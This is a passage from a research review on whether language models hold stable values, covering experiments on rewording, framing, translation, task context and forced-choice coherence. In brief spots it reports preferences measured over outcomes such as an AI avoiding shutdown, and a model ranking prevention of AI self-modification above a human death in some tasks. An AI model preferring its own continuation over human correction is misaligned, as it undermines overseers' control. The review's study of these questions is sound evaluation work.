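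Nair and Wang's own experiment shows why such results are hard to interpret. They inferred the values of five small open models from short choices in everyday dilemmas, and again from long answers in which the models had to put the arguments for their favourite values first. The two sets of values correlated only weakly. But choosing an action and ordering arguments are different tasks, and someone might start with the most familiar argument rather than the one that decides their choice. The 2026 experiments below avoid this problem by keeping the form of the answer the same while changing the wording or the setting.

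### Rewording medical dilemmas

For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 clinical cases, each with two medically reasonable recommendations that favour different values. In one, the doctor must either hold a psychiatric patient against their will to protect them from harm or discharge them to respect their autonomy. The team told 12 models to answer as an experienced physician and gave each model every case ten times.

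The models were very consistent. For the median model, at least nine of the ten answers agreed in 82 per cent of cases. The cases had no obvious answers, since 25 physicians who took the same test disagreed widely. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option got more than 70 per cent of their votes. The models were no less consistent on the cases that divided the physicians.

The team then tested three leading models on altered versions of the cases. They rewrote the sentences that carried the conflict of values at five levels of intensity, changing between 20 and 100 per cent of the words. To measure noise, they also retested the original cases, and 3 per cent of decisions flipped. The average flip rate stayed below 9 per cent at every level of rewording, but rose to 23 per cent when the team reversed the values. More rewording produced slightly more flips, but the trend explained less than 0.3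 per cent of the variance.

These results are hard to reconcile with the reading that the models have no stable values. If the models constructed each answer anew from the prompt's wording, replacing nearly all the words in the most important sentences should have changed far more decisions. The reversal shows that the models weren't simply ignoring those sentences.

However, 77 per cent of decisions did not change after the reversal. Many of these may have been correct, since a patient's changed wishes don't always outweigh the rest of the case. But the models may also base their recommendations on the medical facts and give the values less weight than their written explanations suggest. The models also had only one role throughout. A model could have firm priorities as a physician and different ones as an insurance adviser, so the results fit the context-dependent reading as well as the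 noisy-expression reading.

### Telling the same story differently

A frame is harder to vary cleanly than a wording, because it is meant to change what the reader notices. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, built a test from about 24,000 scenarios, including moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between personal obligations. They reframed these in three ways:

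- Value-tinted narration retells the scenario so that a particular value stands out. A post with a harmful ideology might become a post that is unsafe for people, or a contested idea that opens a debate.
- A time frame stresses the immediate effects of one option and the long-term effects of the other.
- Vivid narration makes an option more concrete, so that censoring a post becomes hitting a button and stopping it from spreading.

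The team tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It took the majority of ten answers as each model's decision and counted how often the decision flipped. The table gives the flip rates in per cent, with the rate for an ordinary paraphrase in brackets.

| Frame | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-tinted | 39.9 (18.0) | 36.3 (21.4) | 47.2 (21.5) |
| Time | 30.2 (23.3) | 23.0 (15.9) | 37.9 (19.8) |
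| Vivid | 17.4 (18.5) | 8.6 (11.3) | 14.0 (14.0) |

Vivid narration caused no more flips than a paraphrase did, so changing the style alone doesn't make these models flip more often. Value-tinted narration caused roughly twice as many flips as a paraphrase. The paraphrase rates are much higher than in the clinical cases, perhaps because these models are small, though the questions also differ.

The comparison between value-tinted narration and paraphrase isn't quite fair, because Hwang and colleagues always wrote the frame to favour the option the model had not chosen, while a paraphrase favours neither option. The gap therefore shows how easily a one-sided description can change a model's choice, not how much its answers drift on their own. A model that reliably chooses more cautiously when the text stresses danger may even have a stable disposition to avoid danger.

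The frames may also have changed some facts. In one of the team's showcase examples, sacrificing a child would certainly prevent a disaster that might end human civilisation. In the value-tinted version, the sacrifice is "the one action that will prevent it". The original leaves open whether there are other ways to prevent the disaster, which matters a great deal in judging whether the sacrifice is justified. The model that checked the rewrites for quality gave this one full marks. On average, though, it scored value-tinted rewrites lower for preserving the facts than the other two kinds, at 4.4 out of 5 against 4.9.

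One follow-up bears on whether frames hide stable values. The team changed the system prompt (the text that sets up a model before the conversation) to include a general instruction to rely on values. The flip rate fell by 7.8 percentage points for Llama and 10.3 for Qwen, but by only 0.9 for Mistral. The noisy-expression reading would predict the drops for Llama and Qwen, but an instruction that merely made a model stick to its first impression would have the same effect. The instruction also worked less well when placed just before or after the question.

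### Asking in English, Spanish and French

Translating a question changes its wording as well as its language, so a study of language has to show that a particular translation isn't responsible for the result. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tried to do this with the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements that places people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. They gave the official English, Spanish and French versions to five models, four times each, with every statement in a separate conversation.

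All five models scored on the economic left in all three languages, and 14 of the 15 placements were socially libertarian. Some models' positions still varied widely between languages. On a scale from −10 to 10, GPT-3.5's economic score was −5.7 in English but −0.9 in French, while Qwen-2.5's position barely changed. The shifts that didn't depend on a few particular statements were all more than twice as large as their standard deviation across the four runs, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain them.

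To check the effect of translation, the team used software to produce new Spanish and French versions. Of the 13 shifts that had been robust to the choice of statements, 12 remained robust and kept their direction, so the official translations don't explain the overall pattern.

The team then paraphrased the questionnaire in all three languages by translating it into German and back, which changed the results much more. The gap between GPT-3.5's economic scores in English and French fell from 4.8 points to 2.6, and its 2.1-point gap between English and Spanish disappeared. But four of the five models now scored further left in Spanish than in English, which only Mistral Large had clearly done before. On the English version, four models scored 0.9 to 2.5 points further right after the paraphrase, a change as large as many of the differences between languages. Because the team collected these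 answers in a separate session, it doesn't attribute the change entirely to wording.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues conclude that they can't completely separate the effect of the language from the effect of the wording. Their results are also only weak evidence that a model has one set of political values in English and another in Spanish. If it did, the same differences should appear on other questionnaires. A second political test did produce differences between languages, but often for different models or in different directions.

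Weeber and colleagues (2026) found that models' answers to 239 statements from voting advice websites differed very little across five European languages. They had first screened 15 models and kept only the six that passed their robustness criteria. Some of the language differences in other studies may therefore come from models whose answers are fragile in any language.

A model's scores may change while its rank among other models stays much the same. Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models a test of cultural values and varied the role and the topic. They also gave 11 of the models a Russian translation and ran them at a second temperature. The models kept much the same order throughout, although their scores moved by more than 20 per cent of the scale. This suggests that each model has some lasting disposition and that the setting shifts the scores of all the models.

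Levy Yeyati and colleagues found less stable rankings. Four or five of the ten pairs of models swapped places between English and one of the other languages, but some of those pairs were almost tied to begin with.

### The same choice in a news article and a vlog

Mazeika and colleagues' utility scores stayed stable when they rephrased or translated their questions or added unrelated text before them. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether such scores would also stay stable when the task changed. They gave models the same set of choices while the models were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script, and also with no task. They named the task in one line before the question, and in another line after it they told the model to reason within that task before choosing.

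In the first experiment, five models compared 15 countries two at a time on six questions. Four questions were subjective, such as which country has better vibes or cooler people. The other two, about democracy and life expectancy, have more objective answers. The models answered every question 20 times in both orders for each task.

For each model and question, the team took two tasks at a time and tested whether they produced different winners across the 105 pairs of countries. Ten pairs of tasks and six questions gave 60 comparisons per model. The team ran the same kind of test on Llama 3.3 70B after changing only the wording or the temperature.

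| What changed (Llama 3.3 70B) | Significant comparisons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 8 of 150 | 5% |
| Paraphrase | 3 of 30 | 10% |
| Deployment context | 22 of 60 | 37% |

The test counts a difference as significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5 per cent of the time. About 5 per cent of comparisons should therefore be significant even if nothing has changed, which is the figure for temperature. The paraphrase result is also compatible with no effect, since 30 independent comparisons would produce three or more false alarms nearly one time in five. Chance can't plausibly explain 22 significant differences in 60 comparisons. These percentages don't measure the size of the differences, because even a tiny shift can be significant if a model answers enough times.

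Across all five models, 37 per cent of the 300 comparisons were significant. The share ranged from 25 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, to 55 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Five models are too few to show that context matters more as models become more capable, but the result does not support the idea that these effects are a weakness of small models.

All five models also shifted in the same direction. Relative to its own average, each model ranked the countries of the Global South (broadly, the poorer countries) higher when writing a vlog, and those of the Global North higher when it had no task. Random variation would be unlikely to produce the same shift in five models from three countries, but the context-dependent reading predicts a repeatable shift of this kind.

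In their second experiment, Trhlik and colleagues applied Mazeika and colleagues' method to 50 outcomes, including deaths averted, sums of money, animals saved and an AI avoiding shutdown. The models' broad ranking of the outcomes barely changed with the task, with an average rank correlation between tasks of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. Models consistently ranked saving lives above receiving money, and receiving money above going into debt.

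The finer judgements were less stable. About 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks, and outcomes about animals and human lives moved the most. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate (how much of one the model would trade for the other) across the five tasks was 2.47 times the lowest. That figure probably overstates the effect, because noise alone would make the five estimates differ, and a ratio of two scores becomes erratic when either is close to zero. But when the team priced human lives against a fixed sum of money, the rate still varied by a factor of about 1.9.

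Some reversals would matter to anyone relying on the ranking. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when the task was a vlog, and for none in the other tasks. A safety evaluation that used only one of these tasks would have misrepresented the model's priorities.

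Together with the clinical cases, these results favour a mixture of readings. The models have fairly stable broad priorities, which rewording rarely changes, but the setting systematically influences closer choices. This pattern is hard to explain if the answers are just noise, and equally hard if a model applies a single detailed ranking everywhere.

### When a different answer is the right one

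A change of answer between settings may be reasonable. A vlog and a news article have different audiences, so a model that picks one country for the vlog and another for the article may be answering two different questions correctly.

This objection is especially strong for the vlog, because the script is in the first person and the user will read it aloud. The model may be choosing what the user would say, regardless of what it would choose otherwise. Trhlik and colleagues accept that they can't tell whether the model's preferences changed or its guess about what the user expects did.

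Adapting to the audience can't justify differences on the objective questions, such as which of two countries has the higher life expectancy, because the correct answer doesn't depend on who is reading. Yet 31 per cent of the comparisons on the two objective questions were significant, against 40 per cent on the subjective ones. These differences may be factual mistakes that vary with the style of reasoning, and a model that gets a fact wrong in one setting hasn't necessarily changed its values.

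To rule out the objection, a study would have to hold fixed everything that could give a sensible agent a reason to choose differently. That means the facts (including whether other options exist), the people affected and what happens to them, what the model knows about the user, and whose judgement it is asked to give. For example, researchers could ask a model to decide which of two clinics receives a batch of vaccines, with the same patients and the same need each time. The decision would take effect whatever the model wrote, and the model would explain it only afterwards, in a news article or a vlog. If the choice of clinic still varied with the format, the audience wouldn't be a good reason for the difference.

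The researchers would need several wordings for each setting, so that they don't mistake the effect of a single odd phrase for an effect of the setting. They should also vary something that ought to matter, such as how many patients each clinic has, to check that the model's answers depend on the facts of the case at all.

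## Forced-choice tests of whether preferences form one ranking

Even in a fixed setting, a model's choices may not form a single ranking. A model could reliably choose a kayak over a horse, a horse over $500, and $500 over a kayak. Repeating or rewording the question about any one pair would not reveal the inconsistency. To find it, researchers use forced-choice tests, in which the model must pick one of two options, and check whether one ranking accounts for all its picks.

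### Scoring 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of things that might happen, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They gave 23 models (18 open and 5 proprietary) pairs of these descriptions and asked which state of the world the model would prefer. In most experiments they ran each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1, and they averaged the answers over both orders of the options.

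Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about, so the team first asked about a random selection of them. It then fitted a score to each outcome and asked about new pairs of outcomes that had close scores and had appeared in few comparisons, repeating this step several times.

The scores come from a Thurstonian model, a kind of utility model (a statistical model that scores outcomes and predicts choices from the differences). It treats each outcome's score as a random draw from a bell curve with average μ and variance σ². The model behaves as if it drew a score for each of the two outcomes and chose the higher one. The probability of choosing x over y is then

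P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, so Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is about 0.84 and Φ(2) is about 0.98. Suppose a parrot has an average score of 0, a kayak 1 and a horse 2, all with a variance of 0.5, so that the bottom of the fraction is 1 for every pair. The formula predicts that the model will choose the kayak over the parrot 84 per cent of the time, and the horse over the kayak equally often. It also predicts that the model will choose the horse over the parrot 98 per cent of the time, even if nobody has asked it about that pair.

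The scores are more than a summary of the model's choices if they also predict choices they weren't fitted to. Mazeika and colleagues tested this by keeping some pairs out of the fitting and checking whether the scores predicted which outcome the model would choose more often. The predictions' accuracy rose steadily with the models' general capability.

However, the count of correct predictions ignores how strong each preference is. A pair that the model splits 51 to 49 counts the same as one it splits 99 to 1.

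A harder test used gambles. If the scores measure how strongly a model prefers each outcome, and not just the order, then a 50 per cent chance of $100 should score halfway between $100 and nothing. The gap between the gamble's actual score and that midpoint shrank as models became more capable. The same happened when models had to estimate the probabilities themselves, for example when comparing a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election with victories by particular candidates.

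### How many cycles are too many

Mazeika and colleagues also drew random groups of three outcomes and computed the probability of a preference cycle. This probability dropped sharply as models became more capable, to below 1 per cent in the largest.

For comparison, coin flips produce cycles 25 per cent of the time, and a chooser that has a true ranking but gets one choice in ten wrong produces them 9 per cent of the time. Mistakes should be rarer between options that are further apart in the ranking. If the chooser is right 90 per cent of the time about A over B and B over C, but 95 per cent of the time about A over C, the rate of cycles falls to 5 per cent (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.95).

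If a model follows its ranking with the same probability p in each of the three choices, the cycle rate is p(1 − p). A rate of 1 per cent therefore requires a p of about 0.99. This means the largest models' choices were firm and well ordered, at least for a typical group of three options.

However, most people could rank a typical group, such as an asteroid strike, a horse and $10, without thinking much about their values. If the model chose at random in one group in 25 and never produced a cycle in the other 24, the overall rate of cycles would still be only 1 per cent. So the model could still have no settled view on a few per cent of comparisons, presumably the close ones, where values conflict.

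### Order effects as a sign of indifference

Some models choose the same letter even when the two options are swapped. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended to do this with A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with B, mostly on close comparisons. They argue that the models have learned to express indifference this way when the question doesn't allow a tie, and that the habit doesn't show a lack of preferences.

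In one example, GPT-4o chose between a car and a sum of money, with the options shown in both orders. When the sum was $3,000, it answered A both times, which meant choosing whichever option was listed first. It took the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car when it was $1,000. Averaging over the two orders also made the scores better at predicting held-out choices across a wide range of models.

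A simpler explanation could also account for both findings: the model may give a fixed bonus to whichever option is labelled A. Preference can be measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of choosing one option over the other. Suppose the letter A is worth 3 and the model favours the car over $3,000 by 1. When the car is option A, the total in its favour is 3 + 1 = 4, and the model picks it 98 per cent of the time. When the car is option B, the total is 1 − 3 = −2, and the model picks it only 12 per cent of the time. The model nearly always answers A, even though it prefers the car. If the money is raised to $10,000, so that the model favours the money by 6, it nearly always picks the money in either position.

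Averaging would improve predictions on this account too, because it cancels a bonus unrelated to cars or money. But it would also understate the preference. The average of 98 and 12 per cent is 55 per cent, whereas the model would choose the car 73 per cent of the time if the letters had no effect.

The two accounts predict different answers when the sum changes slightly. If GPT-4o were exactly indifferent between the car and $3,000, it should choose $3,100 over the car in both orders. If it instead kept answering A at every sum from $2,000 to $6,000, it couldn't be indifferent at all of them unless it didn't care about an extra $4,000. The published example uses only $1,000, $3,000 and $10,000, so it doesn't show which account is right.

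### Firm about content, sensitive to presentation

A cleaner test offers a model two identical options, since the only sensible attitude is then indifference. Buchanan and Foster (2026) did this in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* with investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk). They tested twelve models without reasoning. For the seven open models, they read the preference for each answer letter directly from the logits, the raw scores a model assigns to possible next tokens.

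Nine of the twelve models put more than 95 per cent of their probability on one letter, on average, when both letters stood for the same portfolio. This supports half of the claim about order effects, since models fall back on a fixed letter when there is nothing to choose between. Buchanan and Foster report that the letter mattered only when the portfolios were identical or nearly so. Their results don't show whether the letter is a learned signal of indifference or just a habit that appears when nothing else is at stake.

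The researchers then cancelled the effect of position and tested whether the choices made economic sense. The results differ greatly between tests of the options' content and tests of a feature that should not affect the choice.

| Test | What a coherent chooser does | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | prefers a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 for all twelve models |
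| Transitivity | having ranked A over B and B over C, ranks A over C | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Identical options | gives each letter half the probability | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Irrelevant third option | keeps the same odds between A and B when a clearly worse C appears | 0.122 to 0.920 |

Choosing at random would score 0.5 on the transitivity test, because the third choice would agree with the first two half the time. Every model scored above 0.95 except Claude 4.5 Haiku, which scored 0.857. Its choices formed a cycle in one chain out of seven, which is a fair amount given that each portfolio consists of two numbers.

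The test with an irrelevant third option found much larger departures. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 0.122, which corresponds to the odds changing by a factor of about 15. Odds of 30 to 1 in favour of A might fall to 2 to 1 when an option that nobody should want is added. The model still favours A, so its ranking is unchanged, and an observer would notice no difference at temperature zero. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of preferences is fairly stable but their strength isn't.

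The scores vary partly because these indices compare probabilities, so a model whose probabilities change steeply in response to small differences gets a worse score for the same underlying bias. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B did best on both presentation tests, but its logits also responded least to differences between portfolios, about a fortieth as much as Gemma 4's.

Still, a simple rule described the choices well. Buchanan and Foster scored each portfolio by its expected return minus a penalty for risk. They used one number per model to set the size of the penalty, so the rule could not simply restate each model's choices. After they removed the effect of position, the rule accounted for 89 to 98 per cent of the variation in the open models' preferences.

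### Averaging can create a ranking

Moral choices were less orderly. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. In each short story, somebody violated one of seven principles, such as loyalty, sanctity or care for others' feelings, giving 21 pairs of principles to compare. The team used six sets of stories of differing severity and presented each set to every model in both orders, which produced 60 sets of choices. The team read the probabilities from the first token of each answer, before any reasoning.

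In 36 of the 60 sets, the majority choices fitted a single ranking of the seven principles. If the majority for each of the 21 pairs of principles were random, only about one set in 416 would do so (7! divided by 2²¹). But most of the rankings were weak. When Wasson and colleagues required every choice to follow the ranking at least 90 per cent of the time, only 8 sets passed, and 6 of these came from GPT-5.2.

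Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or changed which choices contradicted it, in 26 of 30 cases. In one of these, the model Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and as the second least bad in the other. Most of the other principles also moved from one end of the ranking to the other. If order effects only broke ties, Grok must have been close to indifferent between nearly all the principles on the list.

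A model might even pass the transitivity test because of such a bias. Suppose a model always picks the first option, and the test always lists physical harm before unfairness, unfairness before disloyalty, and so on. The model's choices would form a perfect ranking, and reversing the order of the options would reverse that ranking.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models ended up with a complete ranking. All four put physical harm first and disloyalty last, as most people do. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the model's 12 sets.

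Cases like this are easy to construct. The table gives the probability of each choice in two sets that both contain a cycle.

| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Majority choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 | A over B, B over C, C over A |
| Second set | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.90 | B over A, C over B, A over C |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | A over B, B over C, A over C |

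Averaging the two sets of answers produces a consistent ranking that describes neither set. A user who asks a question once, in one order, gets an answer from only one of the sets.

Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over the order of the options, so this is a reason for caution about their results, though it doesn't refute them. If position adds a fixed bonus, averaging is a sensible way to remove it, although it compresses the preferences. Wasson and colleagues also averaged over stories of different severity. A model may have good reason to rank a minor betrayal against a minor injury differently from a grave betrayal against a grave injury, so variation between those sets needn't be inconsistency, as Wasson and colleagues acknowledge.

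### One noisy ranking or several

Conversely, averaging can produce a cycle from consistent rankings. Suppose a model answers a third of the time from the ranking A, B, C, a third from B, C, A and a third from C, A, B. Overall, it chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. The political theorist Condorcet described this paradox in voting.

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue that something similar happens in language models. They asked seven open models to compare 50 items, two at a time, in each of four tasks. Two tasks had right answers (which city is larger, and which isotope has the longer half-life) and two did not (which joke is funnier, and which person a runaway car should hit).

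If a model's choices come from a single ranking with the same noise on every item, they must meet a stricter condition than having no cycles. If such a model chooses A over B 80 per cent of the time and B over C 70 per cent of the time, it must choose A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. In nearly every combination of model and task, the models broke this rule more often than such a ranking would allow, even when the wording and the order of options were fixed.

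Chawla and colleagues name the Thurstonian model of Mazeika and colleagues as an example of what they are testing, but a failure on this particular test would not rule that model out. The model lets every outcome have its own variance, and outcomes with a large variance can break the rule even when all the choices come from one ranking. Suppose A, B and C have average scores of 1.5, 1 and 0, with variances of 8.5, 0.5 and 0.5. By the formula, B beats C 84 per cent of the time. A beats B 57 per cent of the time but beats C only 69 per cent of the time, less often than B does, because A's score varies so much.

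The outcome with the higher average always wins more than half the time, so no choice of variances can explain a cycle of majority choices. Chawla and colleagues report such a cycle in OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

They then fitted a statistical model with several rankings, in which each answer comes from one ranking drawn at random. It often predicted held-out choices better than a single ranking with equal noise. The number of rankings needed varied widely. One was enough in 8 of the 28 combinations of language model and task. For the runaway car, Gemma 4 31B needed one and DeepSeek-R1 14B needed nearly five, although the method becomes less reliable around that number.

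The factual tasks make it doubtful that the rankings are rival sets of values within one model. OLMo 3 7B also needed nearly five rankings to compare the populations of American cities, where the right answer doesn't depend on values. The extra rankings may reflect different cues, such as how famous a city is, that affect the answer on different occasions.

If a model does have several value rankings, the result is a variant of the context-dependent reading in which chance, rather than the setting, determines which ranking the model uses. Single questions can't show whether the model keeps using the same ranking. A series of choices within one conversation could, because if the model does keep to one ranking, those answers would agree with one another more often than answers from separate conversations.

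### Strengthening one feature at a time

The tests described so far used a fixed list of outcomes. Ajayi and colleagues tested whether a ranking extends to new outcomes whose place in it should be obvious. They turned statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list into ladders of seven steps, with the original statement in the middle. Each step up strengthens a single feature that makes the outcome worth choosing, much like going from a poor generator to an excellent one.

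A model wrote the ladders, and people revised some of them. Another model, GPT-5.5, then judged them, and Ajayi and colleagues kept the 100 that passed all of its checks. They compared every step with the same 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each at temperature zero, and reversed the order in half of the trials. Each pairing of a ladder with a statement gives a curve of seven win rates, for a total of 3,000 curves per model tested.

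A model that prefers a good generator to some other outcome should not reject an excellent generator in favour of that outcome, so the generator's win rate should never fall as the steps go up. Ajayi and colleagues call this strict monotonicity, although it allows ties. The table shows three possible curves, as wins out of 20.

| Curve | Step 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
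| Steady rise | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 15 | 18 | passes |
| One dip | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 9 | 15 | 18 | fails |
| Flat | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | passes |

When models compared two steps of the same ladder, they picked the higher one 97.3 per cent of the time on average. But only 59.5 per cent of their curves were monotonic, so their choices didn't always follow the ladder's order when the alternative came from outside it.

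The two averages cover slightly different sets of models. The second includes a base model (one with no training as an assistant) that scored 10.1 per cent and has no figure for the first test. Without it, the second average is 62.8 per cent. The base model's low score may also be partly due to how the team measured it. The team read exact probabilities for that model, which almost never tie, whereas counts out of 20 at temperature zero tie constantly.

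The high figure within ladders is also partly due to selection, because the judge had already removed ladders on which it disagreed with the intended order. The judge found that all six steps changed only one feature in just 9 of the 146 candidate ladders. It rejected 22, and Ajayi and colleagues kept the 115 inconclusive ones as candidates. If a step also changes something else, a dip may be a reasonable response to that other change.

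The table below shows the six models the team tested both with and without reasoning. The right-hand columns give the percentage of curves with a statistically significant upward trend, including curves with a dip.

| Model | Monotonic, no reasoning | Monotonic, reasoning | Rising trend, no reasoning | Rising trend, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 | 86.1 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 | 82.3 | 70.0 |
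| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 | 77.2 | 66.3 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9 | 74.0 | 89.6 | 74.3 |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 | 79.1 | 75.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 | 63.5 | 58.0 |

GPT-5.4 scored below the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini in both conditions, which doesn't fit the claim that coherence grows with capability. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 60.0 per cent, slightly higher than GPT-5.4 did even with reasoning.

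The two measures in the table rank the models very differently. GPT-5.4-Nano without reasoning came last on monotonicity but second on rising trends. At least 61 per cent of its curves (86.1 minus 25.3) rose significantly overall but failed the monotonicity test because they dipped somewhere. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the best monotonicity score of any model but the fewest rising curves. At least 22 per cent of its curves passed the monotonicity test without rising significantly, and Ajayi and colleagues describe its curves as notably flat.

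A flat curve is consistent with coherent preferences. If the alternative is an asteroid strike, a sensible agent takes the generator whatever its quality. But a flat curve is a weak test, because a model that ignored the generator's quality would produce the same curve. A model can therefore score better on this measure either by responding to the steps more consistently or by responding to them less.

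Reasoning probably did some of each. It reduced the share of rising curves in all six models, so flatter curves may account for part of the higher scores. But for GPT-5.4-Nano, a statistical model based on the steps predicted held-out choices considerably better with reasoning, which flatter curves alone wouldn't explain. Reasoning didn't help every model, since GLM-4.5-Hybrid's monotonicity fell by nearly nine points with it.

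Some dips also matter more than others. Suppose a model picks step 4 over some statement in 15 of 20 trials but picks step 5 over it in only 13. The model still prefers both steps to the statement, and its majority choices contain no cycle. This fall breaks the strict condition that Chawla and colleagues tested, but unequal noise could cause it. If the count instead fell from 15 to 5, the model would prefer step 5 to step 4, step 4 to the statement, and the statement to step 5, which no ranking allows. The monotonicity score counts both falls equally.

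Ajayi and colleagues stress that the models committed firmly to individual choices that did not form one consistent ranking. But at temperature zero even a slight preference appears firm, so a tiny difference between two steps can look like a complete reversal.

They also argue that the failures can't be mere noise, because noise would affect all topics equally, whereas failures were more common on contested topics such as religion and personal freedom. But religion is represented by only one ladder and personal freedom by three, so a few awkward ladders could produce the same pattern.

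Their evidence that the choices are ordered is stronger. They fitted a simple statistical model to 80 per cent of the comparisons for each ladder and used it to predict the rest. In 95 per cent of cases, its predictions were significantly better with the steps in their true order than with the steps shuffled. The language models' preferences clearly respond to the valued feature, though unevenly.

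### What a good fit can establish

A good fit on held-out pairs shows that something stays the same across a model's choices. This is evidence against the simplest version of the no-stable-values reading, in which a model constructs each answer from scratch. It also shows that random cycles and order effects are compatible with a stable underlying ranking, as the noisy-expression reading holds.

A model's choices can form a consistent ranking without reflecting its values. A model that always chose the longer description would have no cycles, and a utility model would predict its held-out choices almost perfectly. Mazeika and colleagues ruled out some superficial rules by changing the wording, language and labels, but ran these checks only on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The gambles and the ladders are better evidence of values, because a rule about length or word choice would be unlikely to produce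 the right choices in both.

A good fit also doesn't show that a model has only one ranking. In a study of political bias, Mazeika and colleagues told a model to answer as various American politicians and fitted scores to each. The scores for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump at only 0.13, though the model's weights were the same throughout. When the prompt names no one, the same method recovers the ranking of whichever character answers by default, as the context-dependent reading would predict.

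The ranking can also conflict with a model's stated values. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They note that the same model may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked directly. The calculation relies on a smooth curve that relates each good's score to its quantity. The team left out goods that fitted the curve badly, so the results would omit goods for which GPT-4o has no steady exchange rate.

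If the denial and the choices disagree, the fitted scores don't show which is the better guide to the model's values. They help predict further choices between A and B. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions instead, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their own highest-scoring option a little over 60 per cent of the time. That is far too often for coincidence if there are many paintings to choose from, but the scores still failed to predict more than a third of the answers.

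## Tests of whether preferences guide what a model does

A language model could rank kayaks, horses and averted deaths consistently without ever acting on that ranking. In the forced-choice tests, the conversation ends once the model writes the letter of its chosen option. The chosen outcome doesn't happen, and the model has no chance to act to bring it about.

An agent with a goal works harder, picks another plan or gives something up when doing so can achieve the goal. If a model ranks saving 60 pandas far above saving a jellyfish but does exactly the same work for either, the ranking predicts little beyond its answers to one type of question.

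Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report when asked, from revealed preferences, which observers infer from choices that have consequences. A shopper may say she prefers free-range eggs but buy the cheapest box every week. Researchers who study language models use the term "revealed preferences" loosely, and some apply it to a model's choice in an imagined dilemma, where the choice has no consequences. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, use it only for choices that the model then has to carry out.

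A model's decisions can expose contradictions that its statements would hide. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model for its probabilities and decisions, then look for the costs that best explain the decisions. Suppose a model estimates that a patient has a 30 per cent chance of infection and recommends treatment. Let M be the cost of missing an infection and T the cost of treating a healthy person. Treatment makes sense only if 0.3M > 0.7T, so M must be more than 2.3 times T. If the model withholds treatment from a similar patient with a 40 per cent chance, then 0.4M < 0.6T, so M must be less than 1.5 times T, and no pair of costs fits both decisions. According to Wang and colleagues, the paper found only moderate coherence in the models' choices.

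### Writing for a preferred outcome

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models write better when a preferred outcome depends on it. They fitted utility scores to each of seven models' forced choices between outcomes. The models included DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, and the outcomes were human lives saved (grouped by religion or nationality), animals saved, and political policies. The scores predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average, and they almost always rose with the number of lives saved.

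The models then entered imaginary competitions in four kinds of writing: persuasive essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the piece won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three other models judged each pair of texts in both orders, without seeing the outcomes.

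Zhou and Ackerman also changed other parts of the prompt to check that the models could write better or worse and that the judges would notice the difference. The table shows how often the first version won, leaving out ties.

| First version | Second version | First version won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6 |
| Plea for maximum effort | No plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8 |
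| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7 |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3 |

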